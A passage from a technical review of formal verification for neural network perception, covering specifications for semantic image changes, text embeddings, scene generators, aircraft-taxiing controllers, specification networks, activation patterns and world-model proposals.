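With more than half of the problems undecided, it is hard to know whether the lack of counterexamples for time-warping is a sign that these changes preserve the signal's structure, as the draft suggests. The only image change was motion blur, and its strength greatly affected the results. For z up to 0.1, VeriS proved 523 of 540 problems, but for z up to 1 it proved 202 and found counterexamples for 294.

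Duong and colleagues also tried the 3,564 filter problems with boxes that contain all the filtered inputs and could not prove any of them. They concede that tighter boxes might exist, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well boxes can work.

### Camera motion

Rotating a flat picture is a reasonable model of a camera rolling about its own axis, but moving the camera through a room is more complicated to model. In MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark, an image classifier's prediction must not change when the camera moves slightly.

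A specification of camera motion needs the depth of each point in the picture as well as its colour. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 100 pixels. A point one metre to the side of its line of sight then appears 100/d pixels from the image centre, where d is the distance ahead in metres. If the camera moves forward by 10 centimetres, such a point 2 metres ahead moves from 50 to 52.6 pixels from the centre, while one 10 metres ahead moves only from 10 to 10.1. No single scaling of the picture produces both shifts. The motion may also reveal parts of the background that the original picture doesn't show.

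### Changes without a formula

Semantic perturbations are changes that people describe by their meaning, such as snow, fog and ageing. Nobody has a short formula for how snow changes a photograph of a street sign, but a generative model, a network that produces images from a few numbers, can learn an approximation. Researchers train the model on pairs of images, such as a clear photograph and a foggy version of it, until it can turn a clear image x and a short list of numbers z into a plausible foggy version G(x, z). The perturbation set around x is then all the images G(x, z) for which z has size at most δ.

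Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, place such a generator in front of a classifier and verify the combined network over z. The competition's Distribution Shifts benchmark also uses learned sets. Wu and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified test images for each change and counted how many they could prove:

| Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
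|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, shearing | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These numbers are hard to use because δ has no physical unit. The generator rescales z for each image, so the same δ can mean light fog in one picture and heavy fog in another. An engineer can compare a proven rotation limit of 10° with how a camera is mounted, but δ = 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular visibility in metres.

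Such a proof also assumes that the generator's images include the real changes. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that, if training went well enough, a real changed image will with high probability lie close to some G(x, z). Even then, the real image is usually slightly outside the set of generated images, and the proof covers only that set. Adding a small ℓp ball around each generated image would close this gap if the ball's radius were at least as large as the generator's error, but it would make the proof harder.

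Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, describe a worse failure. If the generator never learned to draw eyeglasses, none of its images will include them, and the verifier may report that eyeglasses don't affect the classifier. When verification fails, users can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, but a proof comes with no image to check.

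Hanspal and Lomuscio verify classifiers without generating images. They keep the classifier's first layers unchanged and attach an invertible layer that translates the features these layers detect into a code. The verifier starts from a set of codes, inverts the added layer to recover the features, and checks only the rest of the classifier. The set can be a line between the codes of two photographs, a range along one attribute such as viewing angle, or a box around one code. This takes less computation, and poor image quality no longer affects the result. But the specification now depends partly on the classifier's first layers, so specifications with the same name may cover different changes for different classifiers. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that the codes may still miss some of the intended changes.

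Two measurements would show whether a learned set is any good. The first tests whether the set contains real changes, using pairs of photographs that the generator has not seen, such as the same street signs in clear weather and in snow. It is the share of pairs for which a search finds a z within the limit that reproduces the snowy photograph closely enough. The second tests whether the set contains too much, by asking people whether random images generated from it still show the same sign. Without the first measurement, a high rate of proofs may only mean that the generator produces very mild snow.

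### Reworded sentences

Text adds another difficulty because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. Language systems first turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The competition benchmark safeNLP builds its 1,080 specifications by computing embeddings for reworded versions of a sentence and drawing a box around the resulting points. The network must assign the same class to every point in the box.

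Every point in a box of pixel values is at least an image that a screen could display, but most points in an embedding box don't correspond to any sentence. The box contains infinitely many points, while there are only finitely many sentences of, say, up to 20 words. A counterexample may therefore correspond to no text that a user could type.

A proof can also mislead, because the box it covers may leave out some rewordings of a question and include sentences that mean something else. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and three ways of asking "Am I talking to a robot?" are embedded at (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9). The smallest box containing them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. A fourth wording at (0.45, 0.6) lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. If "I was talking about a robot" is embedded at (0.3, 0.6), it lies inside,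 and any network that meets the specification must treat it as the same question.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap. A complete system turns an object into numbers, passes them through a network, and turns the output into an answer, but the verifier checks only the network. For text, users can measure part of the gap by embedding new rewordings and counting how many fall inside the box, then doing the same with sentences that should get a different answer.

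### Realistic changes around one example

A guarantee over a realistic perturbation set is still local if it covers only particular starting images. Super-DeepG's 98 MNIST proofs cover every rotation of up to 30°, but only for 98 particular digits. Similarly, a proof about fog in one photograph doesn't cover other photographs. A global guarantee would also have to cover every starting image, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's search did for brightness.

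## How to specify a perception task that has no formal definition

People who ask whether a self-driving car's camera system is safe usually want to know whether it detects every pedestrian, not just those in a set of labelled photographs. As a specification, this would be:

for every image x: if x shows a pedestrian at position l, then f(x) reports a pedestrian at l.

A verifier can't use a specification that contains "x shows a pedestrian at position l" until somebody replaces that phrase with a formula about pixel values. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about pedestrians that Bollig makes about dogs, which is that an exact test would already solve the detection problem. Perception tasks often have only a few possible answers, so finding the right one isn't much harder than checking it. Given a perfect checker for ten classes, a program could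 try all ten and return the one that passes. In some other areas of computing, finding an answer is much harder than checking it, as when recovering two large primes from their product.

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assumes that engineers can completely specify what each component must do to be safe. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) doubt that this is possible for recognizing pedestrians, because rules only partly capture such categories and people also need examples. They don't accept a training set as a substitute, since it is finite and may contain few of the rare, dangerous situations. They estimate that without a specification, engineers can use only about half of the verification and testing methods that the standard recommends. Even this assumes that engineers can understand how the component works internally,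 which is rarely true of a neural network.

### Scene generators

If a program draws the image from a description of the scene, the right answer is known in advance. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore propose including the simulator in the specification. Let s be a list of scene parameters, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, and let g(s) be the image that the simulator draws. The perception network p must then recover the parameters to within some tolerance:

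for every scene s: ‖p(g(s)) − s‖ ≤ ε.

Realistic driving simulators are too complex for current verifiers. The example in *CAMUS* uses a short script that draws one-pixel obstacles, and the paper leaves the results to a later version.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, replaced a driving simulator with a decoder, a small neural network trained to imitate it. They collected 10,000 images of a lane marking from the simulator and reduced them to 16 × 16 pixels. The decoder turns a distance and a viewing angle into such an image, and a separate network estimates the distance from the image. The specification for the two networks joined together is that the estimated distance must be within 0.25 m of the distance given to the decoder.

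A region of distances and angles was divided into 400 cells. In about 208 hours of computation, the solver proved the specification on 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. Each counterexample is a physical position, so an engineer can see where the estimates go wrong. One problem area was close to the marking, and another was nearly 3 metres from it.

This decoder produces exactly one image for each position, so the proofs don't cover the same position in different light or with a worn marking. A second experiment added an input for a break in the line. Even with a tolerance of 0.5 m, the solver verified only 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

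Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a complete control loop. Their controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway, using 8 × 16 images from a wing camera. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two latent inputs. These latent inputs have no fixed meaning and account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The proof has four steps:

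1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering commands that the controller can give on any image the generator can produce there.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error of less than 10°, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds. Katz and colleagues also proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large range of starting states. The main exceptions are states where the aircraft starts near the edge pointing outwards and probably can't turn in time. Because the specification concerns the aircraft's path, it allows the network to make errors on individual images as long as the aircraft stays safe.

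The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, partly because it rounds to whole cells at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced this error by joining several time steps into one large network. The earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. They also proved that some states of an emergency-braking system are safe, while the earlier method could not prove this for any state. They state that safety on generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

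Two competition benchmarks use similar generators but check different things. LinearizeNN checks whether the taxiing network's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model, not whether the aircraft stays on the runway. In cGAN, the generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, with four noise inputs for the surroundings. Kaulen and colleagues describe the network that then estimates the distance as the generator's own discriminator, trained alongside it to distinguish real images from generated ones. If both networks had learned to treat a vehicle 15 metres away as 10 metres away, their distances would match and they could pass. The benchmark's proposers present it as a test of generative networks, and a proof shouldn't be read as evidence about a car's perception system.

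### From generated images to real ones

A guarantee about generated images can extend to real ones under two further conditions. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network's distance estimate is wrong by at most 0.5 m on every generated image. The first condition limits how fast the estimate changes, say to at most 2 m per unit of distance between images. The second requires every real image to be close to a generated image of the same scene, say within 0.1. The estimates for the two images then differ by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m, so the error on the real image is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 m.

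A verifier can establish the first two premises, because they concern only the networks. The third concerns every image the camera will ever take, which nobody can list. Katz and colleagues come closest to measuring it. For each training image, they computed the distance to the nearest image the generator can produce for the same state. On their scale, changing one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1. A distance of 0.1 spread evenly over 128 pixels changes each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range, and an ordinary shadow would change them more. At a distance of 3, the bound in the example would be 6.5 m, which is useless for driving.

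The measurement did expose one bad generator, which had stopped producing the dashes of the centre line, a failure called mode collapse. But the measurement used the generator's own training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the latent inputs after their first verification results revealed unrealistic images at the edges. This was sensible, but it let the results influence the specification.

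New photographs would provide better, though still statistical, evidence. If 1,000 random photographs all lay within 0.1 of a generated image, we could be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of images from the same source lie further away. For a camera that takes ten images a second, 0.3% is one image every 33 seconds on average. A different runway, or the same runway in snow, would need a new sample.

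### Specification networks

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second trained network to define the concept. To specify that a car must brake for stop signs, they suggest training a network g to recognise stop signs and requiring of the controller f:

for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The verifier analyses both networks on the same image, so no one has to describe a stop sign in pixels. However, g's errors become part of the specification. If g outputs "yes" for a red advertisement, a controller that correctly drives on will fail verification, but the counterexample will show g's mistake. If g misses a real stop sign, the specification requires nothing of the controller on that image, so verification can succeed even if the car ignores the sign.

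The danger is greatest when both networks miss the same signs, for example because neither was trained on snow-covered signs. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could provide specification networks, which would make the standard more independent of the manufacturer, but these networks would still make mistakes.

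Their experiments used very small networks. One property required f to assign every possible image to a class whenever g did. On MNIST, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, which timed out. On traffic signs reduced to 16 × 16 pixels, it proved the property for every network. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains this. The guarantee could also be vacuous, because the property holds if g never detects its class on any image, and they don't report checking for this.

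Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had earlier tried a similar idea on an Audi network that suggests where a car should drive next. They trained a small classifier to recognise a right-hand bend from the values in the network's late layers. They could then prove that the network never suggests steering far left on such a bend, provided those values stay within the range seen in training, which a monitor has to check while the car is driving. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight. For other concepts, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier was hardly better than chance, probably because the late layers no longer contained that information.

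Cheng and colleagues also calculate how the classifier's misses weaken the proof. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, assuming that the network behaves safely on the training images. This overall probability can hide a larger gap among right bends. If 20% of images show right bends and the classifier misses 5% of those, γ is 1%. The guarantee then holds with 99% probability over all images, but the proof doesn't cover 5% of right bends.

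### Activation patterns

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for a definition inside the network. They first show that regions around known examples cover very little. The largest radius used in the 2021 competition was 0.05 in ℓ∞ distance, and even the two closest images in each MNIST class are much further apart than that. They report that verified regions around the training images contain 0% of the test images.

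Their alternative describes each class by the states of the network's ReLU neurons, which are active (+) when their output is positive and inactive (−) otherwise. For each class, they record which neurons are active on at least 99% of its training images and which are inactive on at least 99%. These neurons form the class's activation pattern, and the others may be in either state. In a toy network with six neurons, eight examples of a class produce the states (+, −, −, +, −, +) and two produce (+, +, −, +, −, +). Only the second neuron varies, so the pattern is (+, any, −, +, −, +).

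The verifier then checks whether the network assigns every input that follows the pattern to the corresponding class. For the digit 1, Geng and colleagues proved this over the whole input space. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, and no test images of other digits. The 84% coverage their abstract gives for MNIST is the figure for 1, the digit with the highest coverage. The patterns for the other digits cover 71% to 82% of their test images, and the paper reports a proof over the whole input space only for 1.

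The 99% threshold is a compromise between covering more images of a digit and excluding images of other digits. If the pattern for 1 includes only neurons that behave the same way on every training image, it covers 1,124 test images of a 1 but also eight of other digits. At a 90% threshold, it covers only 126. On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues used patterns only to shrink ℓ∞ balls, and checked only one wrong class per image. At a radius of 0.12 and a threshold of 90%, they proved three of seven cases.

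One objection is that the specification comes from the network being judged. If a network processes some badly written 7s exactly as it processes 1s, those 7s follow the pattern for 1. The network then misclassifies them, even though the proof that it classifies everything following the pattern as 1 is correct. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows their pattern for 1, and they treat the label as probably wrong. They may be right, but the proof can't establish which digit the image shows.

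The evidence that the pattern means "1" comes from the labelled test images, and the proof adds only that the network's output matches its internal pattern. Such patterns could be useful as a warning system, since an input that follows none of them deserves more suspicion. They work less well as requirements, because retraining the network changes them and a regulator couldn't write them down in advance.

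### Requirements in plain language

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) lets users write requirements such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the action ("occlude"), and a detection model draws a box around the beak in a particular photograph. If the user approves the box, the system writes a query for an ordinary verifier. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

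The language models identified objects and actions correctly in 85% to 100% of cases, but finding the object was harder. On a dataset of bird photographs, the best of four detection settings was right in 55% of cases. At least one of the four was right in 83%, a figure Elboher and colleagues hope future systems can approach.

A usable system couldn't claim 83% accuracy on its own, because it would have to choose the right one of the four results, which the researchers did by checking them by hand. With the best single setting, a careful user would reject 45% of the boxes and get "unknown" each time. If the system showed the results of all four settings and let the user choose, it could reach 83%, but the user would be doing part of the detection.

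The approval step prevents proofs about the wrong part of the image if the user looks carefully. In effect, a person decides what counts as a beak in each photograph, which is hard to do for thousands of images. The published algorithm asks the user to approve only the location, so a misunderstood action or an unsuitable amount of noise could still go undetected.

The user asked for the bird to be classified correctly, but the final query is still for local robustness, restricted to part of one photograph. The bird classifier in the experiments is about 75% accurate, so for roughly one photograph in four, a proof would show that the classifier keeps predicting the same wrong species. Adding the correct label to the query would fix this, but someone would have to supply that label.

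### Human performance as the standard

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) uses human performance as the standard for machine vision. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's decisions either. Experiments with people can show how large a change the requirement should cover. Suppose people recognise pedestrians equally well until fog has removed 60% of a photograph's contrast. The requirement would cover fog up to that level, and the limit would be based on evidence, unlike most choices of ε. But an average over many photographs can hide a few in which even light fog conceals the pedestrian, so the limit suits statistical testing better than a proof about every image. Human performance may also be too low a standard at night, when drivers often miss pedestrians that a car with better sensors could detect.

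### World models

These substitutes are small versions of what David Dalrymple and colleagues call for in their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of high-stakes AI systems to provide a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The taxiing proof has all three, with the generator and the equations of motion as its world model. Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that such proofs apply to models rather than to the world, and that sufficiently accurate models of complex real situations are out of reach. The framework addresses this by allowing a world model to include its own uncertainty and a guarantee to be a bound on the probability of harm. This works fairly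 well for the aircraft's motion, because engineers can measure the error in their equations and add a margin. It is much less convincing for camera images, because nobody yet knows how large the margin should be.
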